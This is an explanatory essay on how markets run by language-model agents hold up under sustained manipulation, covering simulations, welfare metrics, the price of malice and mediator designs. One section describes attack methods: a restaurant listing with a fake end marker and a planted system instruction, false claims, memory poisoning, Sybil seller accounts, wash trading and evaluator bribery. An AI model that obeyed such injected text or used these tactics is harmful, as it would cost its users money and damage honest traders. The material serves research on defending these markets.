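# How well markets run by AI agents withstand sustained manipulation

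## What is a market of AI agents, and where can it be attacked?

In a market of AI agents, software programs search for goods, bargain, buy and sell on behalf of people or firms. Each program runs on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which takes in text and produces text in reply. The model becomes an agent when other software connects it to the market. This software gives the model a text description of the market's current state (incoming messages, money left, goods on offer). The model reasons in writing about the situation and picks an action from a fixed list, such as making an offer or sending a payment. The software then carries out the action, adds the result to the text, and repeats the process.

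Agents differ in how much they may do alone. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in agent commerce, distinguishes four levels, from a program that only advises to one that manages a whole portfolio while its owner sets goals and limits. At the upper levels, no person approves individual purchases. Shops have begun to accept purchases made by agents. According to Search Engine Journal's *Selling To AI*, OpenAI and the payments company Stripe launched a checkout inside ChatGPT in September 2025, and Google and Shopify presented a competing standard in January 2026. The AI Agent Index (2025), which documents 30 prominent agents, puts those that operate a web browser at levels 4 and 5 of its own autonomy scale, with limited human intervention. When both buyer and seller use agents, trade can run faster than any person can follow. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin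 and colleagues, 2025) argues that safeguards must be in place beforehand because live human oversight will often be impossible.

### One purchase, from search to delivery

Every market has rules by which participants find each other, agree on terms, exchange goods and settle disputes. These rules form the market mechanism, and in a market of agents much of it is code. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulates such a market, in which some agents shop on behalf of customers and others represent restaurants or contractors.

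One invented customer, Alice Babel, wants a plate of crispy flautas at a place with outdoor seating and live music. Her agent sends a search query, and the market returns a list of restaurant agents with short descriptions. The list doesn't show which restaurants can meet the request or at what price, so her agent writes to some of them to ask. The restaurants' agents answer in ordinary sentences. One sends an order proposal, a structured offer with items, quantities and prices, and Alice's agent accepts by sending a payment that identifies the proposal. A fifth action, "receive", lets each side collect what the other has sent.

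The meals are simulated, so the researchers score each purchase as its value to the customer minus the price. Alice's meal is worth twice the average price of the dishes if the order covers every dish and amenity she asked for, and nothing otherwise. If that average is $11, a matching order at $10 leaves her $12 better off. The same food at the same price from a restaurant without the live music she asked for leaves her $10 worse off, so an agent can lose its user's money without any theft.

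*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) lets agents choose whether to deliver what they trade. Its 18 agents barter three goods, and each agent can produce only one of them and benefits only from the other two. An agent that receives an offer can accept it, reject it or defect, which means taking the other side's goods without delivering its own. An agent loses 1 point for each unit it makes and gains 3 for each needed unit it consumes, so one that makes two units and swaps both for goods it needs ends the round with 3 + 3 − 2 = 4 points. It ends with 1 point if one of its two partners defects and −2 if both do. Defectors keep their own goods and can offer them to someone else.

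### A working example without attackers

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents traded things that people actually owned. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, recruited 69 of its employees in December 2025 and gave each a budget of $100. Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted to bargain. Their agents then posted listings and haggled in the office's Slack channels, and no human stepped in until the trading was over. More than 500 items were listed, and the agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. Afterwards the employees met and exchanged the goods, which included a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls.

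Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel and honoured the deals from only one, in which every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In two of the other versions, each participant had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Participants with Opus completed about two more deals on average than those with Haiku. Across all completed deals, Anthropic estimated that an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, where the median price was $12. One broken folding bike sold for $65 when Opus was the seller and $38 when Haiku was, to the same buyer. Yet participants rated the two models' deals as almost equally fair (4.05 and 4.06 on a scale of 1 to 7, with 4 as the fair middle). If people do not notice that a weak agent has cost them money, they may not notice when a manipulated one does, though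 Anthropic did not test that.

The experiment had no planned attackers, and Anthropic says it did not make the market especially competitive or adversarial. It also had protections that an open market lacks. The traders were colleagues who had volunteered and who exchanged the goods in person. Anthropic settled the money itself, through a gift card at the end, so a seller could hardly have kept both the payment and the goods. *Project Deal* is therefore good evidence that agents can find partners and agree on prices in free conversation, but it has little bearing on how they cope with someone who wants to cheat them.

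In these experiments, an honest agent trades for its own or its user's gain and does not aim to harm the market. It may bargain hard and be thoroughly selfish. Ng and Shen's ordinary traders count as honest, though the label is a little generous because their instructions deny them any loyalty to others and they remain free to defect. An attacker either gains from deceiving others (a swindler) or seeks to lower their gains (a saboteur). The difference matters because a saboteur may carry on at a loss, while a swindler stops when deception is no longer profitable.

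### Five points of attack

An agent relies entirely on the text it receives, and strangers write much of that text. The most direct attack is prompt injection, in which the attacker places text where an agent will read it and words it so that the agent treats it as an instruction. Bansal and colleagues wrote a restaurant listing that began with a few lines of ordinary description, followed by a fake marker for the end of the listing and a supposed system instruction that customer agents must always choose this restaurant. According to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), current language models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt. The user's request and the restaurant's advertisement reach the model as one stretch of text. The agency's researchers think developers may never be able to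 close this gap completely, as Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* reported in December 2025.

An agent that faithfully follows its user's wishes can still make bad choices if it holds false beliefs about other traders. An attacker can exploit this by lying, without giving the agent any commands. Another of Bansal and colleagues' restaurants claimed a Michelin listing and a James Beard nomination it did not have; others boasted of 50,000 satisfied customers or warned of food poisoning at nearby rivals. People fall for such claims too, and a filter that looks for hidden commands would not catch them. Lies can also get into an agent's memory. Mao and colleagues describe attackers who insert false "learned experiences" into the notes that a long-running agent keeps between sessions, so that its judgement shifts gradually and the change is hard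 to detect.

An agent may also not know how many traders it is dealing with. *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulates a used-car market in which one deceiver runs several seller accounts, each with its own rating and writing style, and uses them all to pass off poor cars as better ones. Computer scientists call this use of false identities a Sybil attack. A buyer who rejects one suspicious listing and picks another may still be buying from the same deceiver, and comparing sellers doesn't help when one deceiver controls them all.

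Agents also take prices as information. In Ng and Shen's market, they see the average exchange rates of the last five rounds as a guide to what goods are worth. Two accomplices could shift such an average by wash trading, that is, by swapping goods with each other at an absurd rate that no outsider had agreed to. An attacker could also tamper with a tool that the agent consults. If a price service falsely reports $80 for something that normally sells for $50, the agent may pay $70 and record a bargain. Limits on individual agents do not help when one false signal pushes many of them in the same direction while each stays within its permissions. Mao and colleagues say this can happen because many agents run on similar models and may react alike.

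The last target is the market's own rules. Some markets for agents use escrow, an arrangement that holds payment or goods until agreed conditions are met. In the Agent Commerce Protocol, a system for trade between agents that Mao and colleagues examined, a separate evaluator agent decides whether the delivered work meets the terms and so whether the seller is paid. A seller who controls or bribes the evaluator can collect payment for worthless work even though the escrow operates as designed. Mao and colleagues count this among their more speculative attacks because few published works demonstrate it directly. There is better, though still rough, evidence of agents trading without such protections. A proposal for a newer standard for agent trade reports more than $3 million in agent-to-agent transactions on the same platform with no escrow or verification, but nobody has audited that figure.

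A market's rules can invite abuse even when nobody hacks the system. The shopping agents in *Magentic Marketplace* favoured the first proposal they received so heavily that a fast response gave a seller 10 to 30 times the advantage that quality did. If a market passes offers to buyers as they arrive, a seller who knows about this bias will invest in speed and neglect quality.

These points of attack are hard to separate in practice. An attacker can use a false identity to tell a lie that contains an injected instruction, which then leads an agent to make a payment. Mao and colleagues build their survey around such chains, in which a failure in one part of a system causes damage in another. Many of the resulting payments cannot be reversed.

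### When the attack goes on

In a single fraud, the victim loses one payment or one shipment. Sustained manipulation, an attack that continues over many rounds, also lets the attacker repeat successful tactics, change failed ones, and return under another name. Mao and colleagues point out that a manipulator who uses agents can operate without pause and adjust to the market's responses in real time.

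Karten and colleagues built the third advantage into their car market as a fixed routine. A seller's reputation there is the share of positive votes among its last ten. When an account's reputation drops below 0.3, the deceiver abandons it and opens a new one, which starts at 0.8. The new account carries no record of buyers' bad experiences with the old one.

Honest agents can learn as well. Ng and Shen's traders keep a lifetime record of every partner and a detailed log of the last five rounds, so they can tell a partner who was always reliable from one who has recently begun to cheat. These records only help if traders can recognise the partner, because a cheat who returns under a new name looks the same as an honest newcomer. In Karten and colleagues' market the sellers are anonymous, so buyers rely on ratings, the quality of past purchases, and the wording and price of the listings. Whether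 honest agents can out-learn an attacker therefore depends partly on their ability and partly on what the market allows them to remember.

### What a market can lose

The first loss is the gains from trade, the benefit that both sides draw from an exchange. The market's welfare is the sum of these gains over all honest participants, minus their costs. At the rate in Ng and Shen's example, 18 agents who all trade successfully create 72 points a round, but if they make goods and nobody trades, the total is negative. Agents also lose goods by holding them for later, because a fifth of each stock spoils every round and the simulation rounds down what remains, so a single leftover unit disappears entirely.

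Buyers may then lose trust, which can reduce even trade that no attacker has touched. In Karten and colleagues' car market, buyers made about ten bids per time step when three of the twelve sellers were fraudulent accounts, and about six when nine were. Some of this caution was sensible because most of the cars on offer had become bad buys, so the drop does not measure how many good deals were lost. But it does show how fraud can affect honest sellers, since buyers who cannot tell them from fraudulent ones pass on their cars too.

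A market can also lose participants, and this loss is the hardest to reverse. In a second simulation by Karten and colleagues, firms compete to sell the same good, and any firm whose cash falls below zero leaves permanently, even if prices return to a sensible level the next day. Real markets attract new firms, given time and some reason to believe that the cheating has stopped. Without new firms, these departures can turn a temporary disruption into a collapse, where trade does not recover without help.

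## How can reduced output be told apart from collapse?

Total output alone can't distinguish reduced output from collapse. For example, two markets might each earn 100 points a round without an attack. Under attack, the first earns 70 points in each of 100 rounds, while the second earns 100 points a round for 70 rounds and then nothing for the last 30. Both finish with 7,000 points, but someone deciding whether to send an agent into round 101 would expect 70 points from the first market and nothing from the second.

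### Two curves

Researchers need two curves to tell reduced output from collapse. One plots welfare over time and shows how far it falls, how long it stays low and whether it recovers. The other plots welfare against the strength of the attack. To draw it, researchers run the same market many times with different shares of attackers, such as 0%, 5%, 10% and 20%, and check whether welfare declines steadily or drops suddenly.

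Graceful degradation means that welfare falls roughly in proportion to the strength of the attack and recovers when the attack ends. Collapse means that trade stops or destroys value for honest participants, and that the market does not recover on its own. Some markets fit neither description. One may lose welfare suddenly when 10% of its agents are attackers, then recover as soon as they leave. Another may lose only a third of its welfare but never regain it. The first market in the earlier example has shown only reduced output, because nobody has yet observed it without its attackers or with twice as many.

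A cascade is a chain in which one participant's failure or withdrawal causes the next. If a parts supplier fails, the workshop that depends on it cannot deliver, and then the workshop's customer fails too. If three businesses instead fail because they all trusted the same false price, the number of failures is the same, but there was no cascade. In a simulation, researchers can check for a cascade by rerunning the market with the first business kept in business and seeing whether the others still fail. A cascade may stop after three failures and leave the market intact, and a market can collapse without a cascade.

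Attack strength is harder to quantify than time. The number of attackers is easy to count but may be a poor measure of strength, because Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) found in *TradeTrap* that small disturbances in a single component of a trading agent could lead to large losses across its portfolio. *TraderBench* (2026), another test of trading agents, deliberately varies severity across four progressive settings that start from a baseline.

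Many designs add attackers while honest traders are also gaining experience. Ng and Shen add attackers to their barter market at rounds 51, 101 and 151 and never remove any, so the honest traders' growing experience can mask the effect of the extra attackers. When they write that the market recovers, they mean that honest traders adapt while the attackers are still there. That is arguably more demanding than recovery after an attack, but it doesn't show what the market would do once the attackers had gone.

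### Does trade still pay, and does the mechanism help?

Ng and Shen measure cumulative utility by adding up the average honest agent's points from each of 200 rounds. They call a mechanism adversarially robust if this total stays positive under the strongest optimised attack, "relative to the no-mechanism baseline under the same attack". This definition contains two tests: whether honest agents still gain from taking part, and whether they gain more than they would without the mechanism.

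A mechanism can pass either test and fail the other. If honest agents end with 200 points under a mechanism and 500 without it, they still gain from trading, but the mechanism has made them worse off. If they end with −50 points under the mechanism and −400 without it, the mechanism has greatly reduced their losses, but they would still do better to leave the market.

Ng and Shen compared eight versions of the market under simple attackers programmed to defect. All eight ended with positive totals, including the version with only free conversation, so the first test does not distinguish between them. Four of the seven versions with an added mechanism ended with lower totals than the version without one. Those four would fail the second test, although each version was run only once, so the order could be partly luck. Ng and Shen ran their optimised attacks only against the mediator, a third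 party that carries out trades for those who delegate to it. Without the same attacks on the unprotected market for comparison, the second half of the definition remains untested under optimised attacks.

A cumulative total also includes gains from before the attack. In the version with a mediator, the average honest agent earned 359 points in the first 50 rounds, before any attacker arrived. If it had then lost 2 points in each of the remaining 150 rounds, it would still have finished with 59 points and passed, even though the market had destroyed value for three quarters of the run. Ng and Shen report that utility stayed positive in every round even under their strongest attack, which rules this out for that run.

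"Strongest" here means the most damaging of six prompts that the researchers wrote one after another. A seventh might do more harm, so a mechanism that passes is known to be robust only against the attacks tried so far.

### The fall and the recovery

Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and colleagues proposed a measure that tracks a system's performance through a disruption. *Cooperative Resilience in Artificial Intelligence Multiagent Systems* (2024) defines cooperative resilience as how well a group of people, machines or both can anticipate, prepare for, withstand, recover from and change in response to events that threaten its common welfare. To measure it, the researchers run the system once without the disruption and once with it. They then mark when the disruption begins, when performance is lowest, and when the system should have settled again.

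The fall score F is the area under the disturbed curve between the first two marks, divided by the area under the undisturbed curve. The recovery score G is the same ratio between the lowest point and the last mark. A value of 1 means that the system did as well as it would have done in peace. The two scores combine into

J = (t + F × length of fall + G × length of recovery) ÷ (t + length of fall + length of recovery),

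where t is the time at which the disruption begins.

The formula gives J = 0.7 for both of the markets described at the start. The first is under attack from the beginning and always performs at 70% of its undisturbed level, so F, G and J are all 0.7. The second has 70 good rounds, then falls instantly and has a recovery score of 0 for 30 rounds, so J = 70 ÷ 100 = 0.7. When the reference level is constant, J is the average again. The markets differ in G, which is 0.7 for the first and 0 for the second, but this difference disappears when the parts are combined.

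Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues cut a run into windows around each disruption, which helps. If the window for the second market starts at round 60, J drops to 10 ÷ 40 = 0.25. But J then depends on where the analyst starts the window, so a reported J is hard to interpret without F, G and the window.

The method suits sustained manipulation because it accounts for change between successive disruptions. When one disruption follows another, the researchers average the two scores and multiply by 1 plus the change from the first to the second. A system that scores 0.6 and then 0.8 gets 0.7 × 1.2 = 0.84, which is higher than either separate score, while one that goes from 0.8 to 0.6 gets 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. This bonus for improvement can mislead. In one of their experiments, three mild disruptions produced a higher score than two, which the researchers attributed to the bonus.

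They tried the method in a simulated orchard where apples regrow only if the agents leave some on the tree. Two bots that harvest without restraint join the group and later leave. In groups run by GPT-4, the stock of apples moved back towards its undisturbed course after the bots left. Agents trained by reinforcement learning, which learn by trial and reward, kept harvesting as before. The curves average only five runs, and the orchard is not a market, because the agents don't make or break deals. Still, the experiment includes attackers who leave, which Ng and Shen's design lacks, so it can show what happens after an attack.

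### Counting bankruptcies, and combining everything

Karten and colleagues judge their market of competing firms mainly by the share that goes bankrupt, with 0.5 as the threshold between stable and unstable. Bankruptcy is a good sign of lasting damage in this model because a bankrupt firm never returns. The threshold is a convention, and with five firms, a run crosses it when the third firm fails. The measure also ignores timing, so a firm that fails on day 5 counts the same as one that fails on day 360.

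Averaging over runs weakens the measure further. Karten and colleagues ran each setting three times. Suppose no firm fails in the first run, one of the five fails in the second, and all five fail in the third. The average bankruptcy rate is 0.4, which counts as stable even though one of the three markets lost all its firms.

To compare models across both of their markets, the price competition and the used-car trade with false sellers, they combine several measures into an Economic Alignment Score:

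EAS = ¼ × [(1 − bankruptcy rate) × (1 − price volatility) + fraud detection rate × (1 − rate of deceptive purchases) + market survival rate + profit].

Karten and colleagues label the four parts of their formula stability, integrity, welfare and profitability. "Welfare" here means the market survival rate, not gains from trade. They calculate what buyers gain or lose on each car but leave this figure out. A steady rise in prices that moved money from customers to firms would raise profitability and need not lower any of the other parts. Because the parts are added together, a model can make up for poor fraud detection with high profits.

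Karten and colleagues also scale each part of the score to the best model in the comparison. Suppose a model's raw figure is 0.4 when the best is 0.5, a ratio of 0.8. If a new model has a raw figure of 0.8, the old one's ratio falls to 0.5 although its behaviour has not changed. They say they intended this because they want to rank models within a group, so no value of the score marks the point at which a market collapses.

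### The price of malice

Game theorists studied the harm hostile participants do long before language models could trade. *When Selfish Meets Evil* (Moscibroda, Schmid and Wattenhofer, 2006) introduced the price of malice with a game about computer viruses. Each computer owner in a network either pays 1 for protection or risks a larger loss, L. A virus then starts at a random computer and spreads through all the unprotected machines connected to it. Malicious owners claim to have protection but do not, so the virus can spread through their machines between groups that looked separate.

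The researchers consider equilibria, situations in which no selfish owner would gain by changing only their own decision. They take the worst total cost that can arise in equilibrium with b malicious players and divide it by the lowest cost that full cooperation could achieve. The price of malice compares this ratio with the one for a purely selfish group:

PoM(b) = ratio with b malicious players ÷ ratio with none.

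A price of 1 means no extra harm, and a price of 2 means costs have doubled. The measure excludes the malicious players' own costs, because those players could otherwise distort it just by hurting themselves.

If the s selfish owners don't know that anyone is malicious, the price grows in proportion to 1 + b²/L + b³/(sL) until b reaches about half of L. Because of the squared term, twice as many attackers can do about four times as much extra damage, so an experimenter who tried only two or three attackers would badly underestimate the harm from twenty. Above that limit, one connected infection can reach every unprotected machine, and the price levels off at an amount proportional to L.

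If owners instead know how many malicious players there are, but not where, and prepare for the worst, more of them pay for protection, which also shields their neighbours. Moscibroda and colleagues point out that the price could then fall below 1, a benefit they call the fear factor. Their theorem for this case sets only a lower limit of about 0.04 on the price, so it allows for a gain but does not establish its size.

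Babaioff, Kleinberg and Papadimitriou (2008), in *Congestion Games with Malicious Players*, object that the earlier measure is a ratio of two worst cases that may come from different networks, so they compare the same network with and without malice. In their model, drivers choose the fastest route through a road network, while a malicious player controls a small share of the traffic and tries to delay everyone else. They define the price of malice as the relative increase in delay per unit of malicious traffic as that share approaches zero, which is the starting slope of the curve of harm against attack strength.

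A small share of malicious traffic can cause a disproportionately large delay. In one example network, honest traffic spreads over several parallel roads, while malicious traffic takes every road in turn. With five roads and delays proportional to traffic, a malicious share of 1% makes everyone else about 4% slower.

It can also be negative. Babaioff and colleagues construct a network in which malicious traffic clogs overused roads and pushes other drivers onto routes where they delay each other less. They call this a windfall of malice. They also sketch a game in which three players can each cooperate, defect or inspect, and inspecting reduces the payoff of both the inspector and anyone who defects. A player who wants only to do harm will inspect, which makes cooperating the best choice for the other two.

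Something similar may have happened in Ng and Shen's market. Honest agents ended up with 14% more utility when the attackers followed the first and crudest attack prompt than when the attackers were simple programs. Ng and Shen attribute this to extra trade from the prompted attackers, but each version was run only once, so the difference could also be due to chance.

A windfall under weak manipulation does not guarantee that a market will withstand strong manipulation. If a market loses 1% of its welfare for each 1% of attackers at first but falls to zero at 12%, its starting slope is 1, which doesn't reveal the collapse. Neither price applies to a market that never settles. Moscibroda and colleagues proved that two malicious players are always enough to keep the virus game from settling, and that in some networks one is enough. The malicious players switch between protected and unprotected,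 their neighbours respond, and each response gives them a reason to switch again.

### Who loses, and who has stopped trading

All these totals and averages can also hide a group of victims. The average is 7 points whether ten traders earn 7 each or seven earn 10 and three earn nothing. Ng and Shen therefore report the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. It adds up the differences in earnings between all pairs of agents, counting each pair twice, and divides the sum by twice the number of agents times their total earnings. It is 0 in the equal market and 420 ÷ 1,400 = 0.3 in the unequal one.

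The Gini coefficient does not help to recognise collapse, because a market in which everyone earns one point is as equal as one in which everyone earns 100. Where agents can make losses, total earnings may also approach or reach zero, and the coefficient then becomes very large or undefined because the formula divides by that total. Plotting a curve for each participant avoids the problem. *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas* (2026), which continues the work on orchards, records each agent's consumption separately for this purpose and uses the Gini coefficient as a supplement.

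Firms that leave the market distort averages in the other direction. Suppose ten firms earn 5 points each, then four go bankrupt and the remaining six earn 7 each. The average among active firms has risen from 5 to 7, but total earnings have fallen from 50 to 42. A fair comparison counts the four bankrupt firms as earning zero.

Agents can also stay in the market but stop trading. If buyers refuse every offer, nobody cheats them, no payment goes missing and the last agreed price never moves, so measures of fraud and volatility would both look excellent. Counting trades can reveal this, but the count is a poor substitute for welfare. Ng and Shen's market with a mediator completed about a third fewer trades than the one without any mechanism, yet produced more utility. Accomplices can also inflate the count by trading with each other.

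Inactivity shows up in bankruptcies only if it costs money. In Karten and colleagues' market of competing firms, each firm starts with $500 and pays $2 in overheads and 5% of its cash in tax each day. A firm that did nothing would go bankrupt on about day 51. Buyers in their used-car market have no such costs and can refuse every offer without losing money. When Karten and colleagues trained a buyer to spot fraud there, they also tracked how often it bought from honest sellers. The rate ranged from 17% to 33% during training, so the buyer was cautious but had not protected itself simply by refusing to trade.

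## How does a mediator make a trade safe?

Traders who refuse every offer can't be cheated, but they gain nothing. If a mediator carries out the exchange, they can trade without that risk. A simple swap of one unit for another shows how this works and how a small change in the rules removes the protection.

### One trade as a game

Suppose two traders have each made one unit of a good that only the other can use. As in Ng and Shen's market, a trader loses 1 point by making a unit and gains 3 by consuming the other's. Suppose also that a trader that keeps its own unit can get 1 point for it later. Each trader decides whether to deliver or withhold its unit without knowing the other's decision.

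If both deliver, each ends with 3 − 1 = 2 points. If only one withholds, it consumes the other's unit and still has its own, so it gets 3 + 1 − 1 = 3. The other spent 1 point on a unit it gave away and received nothing, so it ends with −1. If both withhold, each keeps a unit worth the 1 point it spent, so both end with 0.

Withholding earns a trader one point more than delivering, whatever the other side does. It earns 3 points instead of 2 against a trader who delivers, and 0 instead of −1 against one who doesn't. Two selfish traders who meet once will therefore both withhold and miss out on 4 points between them. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The extra point comes entirely from the unit the trader keeps. If that unit were worthless, a trader facing a reliable partner would get 2 points either way. Valuing it at 1 point is a modest assumption, since the trader can still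 trade it with somebody else.

Talking beforehand doesn't help, because there is no penalty for breaking a promise. Trading repeatedly can help. Suppose each round has an 80% chance of being followed by another, and each trader stops delivering for good once the other has cheated. A trader who cheats then earns 3 points once and nothing afterwards, while one who keeps delivering earns 2 points a round, or 2 ÷ 0.2 = 10 points on average. This only works if the traders recognise each other and expect to keep trading.

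### The delegation rule and its cancel clause

A mediator lets each trader hand over the decision under rules that everyone knows in advance. If both delegate, the mediator swaps the units. If only one delegates, the mediator cancels the trade and both keep what they had. If neither does, they deal directly as before.

When both traders delegate, each earns 2 points. If one of them withholds or delivers directly instead, it triggers the cancel clause and gets 0. Neither can gain by changing only its own decision, so mutual delegation is a Nash equilibrium. But mutual withholding remains an equilibrium, because if only one trader delegates, the trade is cancelled and that trader still gets 0.

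A further assumption is needed to select the better equilibrium. Let p be the chance that the other side delegates and q the chance that it delivers directly. Delegating then earns 2p on average and withholding earns 3q, so delegating is better when 2p > 3q. If traders assume that no selfish trader delivers without protection, q is 0, and delegating is better whenever there is any chance that the other side will delegate too. Traders who deliver without protection make the mediator less attractive, because a cheat can exploit them.

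The cancel clause also ensures that a delegator can never end below 0, regardless of how anyone reasons. Equilibrium arguments rely on the other side wanting points. A saboteur may not want them, so this guarantee matters more once a market is under attack.

If the mediator delivered for a lone delegator instead of cancelling the trade, a delegator facing a cheat would get −1 and the cheat would get 3. Either trader could then turn its 2 points from mutual delegation into 3 by withholding, so mutual delegation would no longer be an equilibrium. Delegating would have the same effect as delivering directly, and selfish traders would go back to withholding, even though the mediator would still fully protect any two traders who both delegated.

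If only one side delegates, a mediator could also withhold that side's unit and leave the other side's alone. The table compares the three rules, with the delegator's points first.

| Rule for a lone delegator | Other side withholds | Other side delivers directly | Is mutual delegation stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel the trade | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Yes |
| Withhold the delegator's unit | 0, 0 | 3, −1 | Yes |
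| Deliver the delegator's unit | −1, 3 | 2, 2 | No |

The withholding rule gives the stronger incentive to delegate, since delegating is at least as good as withholding against every move. The mediator also needs less power, because it controls only the goods of those who delegated. But a trusting trader who delivers directly to a delegator loses its unit to a defection carried out by the mediator.

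In Ng and Shen's market, the traders choose the mediator's rules by proposing designs at the start and then voting. Each design has one rule for when both traders delegate and another for when only one does. The mediator can execute the trade on the proposer's terms, split the difference if the quantities don't match, or cancel. It charges no fee, so a trader who delegates gives up only the option to defect.

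### Mediated equilibrium

The theory behind this comes from Monderer and Tennenholtz's *Strong mediated equilibrium* (2009). Their mediator is reliable and plays for those who ask it to, in a way fixed beforehand, but it can't force anyone to use it. They look for strong equilibria, in which no player can gain by changing their decision alone, and no group can change its decisions together so that all its members gain.

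Strong equilibria are rare, and the trade game without a mediator has none. Its only equilibrium is mutual withholding, but the two traders would both do better by switching together to trade for 2 points each. With the cancel clause, mutual delegation is a strong equilibrium, because neither trader gains by deviating alone and no outcome gives both more than 2. This offers another way to select the better equilibrium, since traders who can talk will agree to delegate and neither will then have a reason to break the agreement.

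Other kinds of mediators need different powers. In *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, Madmon and Tennenholtz (2026) compare mediators that forbid actions, pay for them or merely recommend them. Forbidding requires control over the tools that agents use, and paying requires a system that can enforce payments. Recommending requires hardly any authority, but it can't make the bare trade game safe, because a trader does better by withholding, whatever advice the other trader received. Once the cancel clause is in place, advice to delegate can work, since following it is best if the other side does too.

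A mediator can remove the remaining doubt by promising payments. *Strengthening Nash Equilibria* (2023) cites a separate paper in which Monderer and Tennenholtz showed that such promises can make any equilibrium without random choices the best course for each player, whatever the others do. The mediator promises to pay only if somebody departs from the equilibrium. In the trade game, it could promise 4 points to anyone who delegates alone. Delegating would then be best against every move, and the mediator would pay nothing as long as both players delegated. In an open market, though, two accomplices could take turns as the lone delegator and collect 4 points for each sham trade.

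### Contracts, penalties and escrow

A barter mediator needs little information beyond who has delegated to it, and it needs control over the goods in that one trade. Other protections require more. Under the binding contracts in Ng and Shen's market, a trader who breaks a signed agreement forfeits 6 points to the victim. In the worked trade, a cheat would end with 3 − 6 = −3, and any penalty above 1 would be enough to deter cheating. But to enforce the penalty, the system needs a record of what the traders promised, a way to check whether the goods arrived, and the power to take points from a trader who won't give them up.

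Penalties after the fact also depend on someone starting the process. In another version of the market, a victim can pay 1 point to file a complaint. An adjudicator then checks the public record of trades, and a guilty defector pays 5 points, of which the victim receives 3. Complaining is worthwhile because it lifts the victim from −1 to 1. The fine deters cheating if the chance of conviction is above one in five, because the 3 points gained by cheating, minus the expected penalty, are then less than the 2 points from honest trade. Ng and Shen also tried private sanctions, where an agent spends 1 point to take 3 from another. A victim who does this drops from −1 to −2, so a selfish victim has no reason to do it after a single encounter. All these penalties work only if the culprit can be identified and still has something to lose.

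Escrow avoids the chase by taking both units and releasing them only when both have arrived, which does the same job as a mediator with a cancel clause. But when one side pays money for a service, escrow depends on an evaluator like the one in the Agent Commerce Protocol, whose task is much harder than counting units.

### Do language models use the protection?

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared mediation with three other mechanisms in four games. In each game, selfish reasoning leads the players to an outcome that is worse for all of them than cooperation:

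- In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating costs a player 1 point and gives the other 2.
- In the public goods game, three players each keep 1 point or put it into a pot that grows by half and is shared equally.
- In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices differ, the cheaper seller gets its price plus 2 and the other gets that same lower price minus 2.
- In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more with another, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns. Both get 10 points if they cooperate, but the second player can take 20 and leave the investor with nothing.

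The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points and gave the actions neutral labels to keep the models from recognising a famous game. They ran every combination of models three times and collected more than 50,000 decisions.

Under repetition, the same players kept meeting, with an 80% chance of another round after each one, and could see the last three rounds. Under reputation, players changed partners and saw each new partner's recent record; a fuller version also showed the records of that partner's earlier partners. Under mediation, each model drafted rules for the mediator, all players voted on the drafts, and they played under the winning one. Under contracts, they drafted and voted in the same way, but on payments between players, which took effect only if everyone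 accepted them.

The table gives average earnings on a scale where 0 means that everyone defects and 1 that everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | All six models equally common | After better-earning models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, fuller records | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Reputation | 0.32 | not calculated |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
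| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

For the last column, Tewolde and colleagues calculated what would happen if users gradually switched to the models that earned most. Without a mechanism, this pushes out the more cooperative models, but with repetition, mediation or contracts, it pushes out models that fail to cooperate. The calculation reuses the payoffs from the original games, so it doesn't account for models that learn new strategies over time.

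Scores for mediation varied widely between games. On the same scale, the models reached 0.83 in the prisoner's dilemma and 0.81 in the trust game, but 0.67 in the traveller's dilemma and 0.47 in the public goods game, where three players have to delegate instead of two. GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate even when delegating was in their interest. GPT-4o sometimes worked out which action was best and then chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

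The models also made mistakes when they drafted the rules. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, mutual delegation was an equilibrium under 80–89% of the proposed mediators, and the rate was about 22% lower in the other two games. A vote can filter out bad drafts, and one good proposal was often enough. Still, a market that lets its agents write the rules for cases where only one agent delegates should check those rules.

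Tewolde and colleagues also prove that all four mechanisms can support cooperation in equilibrium, assuming full records in the case of reputation, although universal defection remains an equilibrium. The differences in the table therefore come from how the models used the mechanisms. None of the players set out to harm the others, and the mediator always followed its rules. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may not have the same difficulties with delegation.

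### How the cancel clause stops a cascade

A defection can do more damage by discouraging later trades than through the lost unit. Suppose an honest trader believes that its next partner will deliver with probability h. Delivering directly earns it 2h − (1 − h) = 3h − 1 on average, which is positive only if h is above one third. A trader who has just lost a unit may lower its estimate of h below one third and stop producing. Its usual partners then find nobody to trade with, become more suspicious, and may also withdraw.

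With the cancel clause, a trader who delegates to the mediator expects a payoff of 2h, where h is the probability that the partner also delegates. This payoff is never negative, so even a very suspicious trader has no reason to leave the market, and one defection no longer makes the next trader withdraw.

This result depends on goods keeping their value. If a kept unit is worth s instead of 1, its maker is left with s − 1 after a cancelled trade, and trading is worthwhile only when h > (1 − s) ÷ (3 − s). At s = 0.5, the partner must delegate more than one time in five. At s = 0, the threshold is one third, the same as without a mediator. In Ng and Shen's market, a single leftover unit spoils before the next round, so the cancel clause helps a trader only if it can find another partner quickly.

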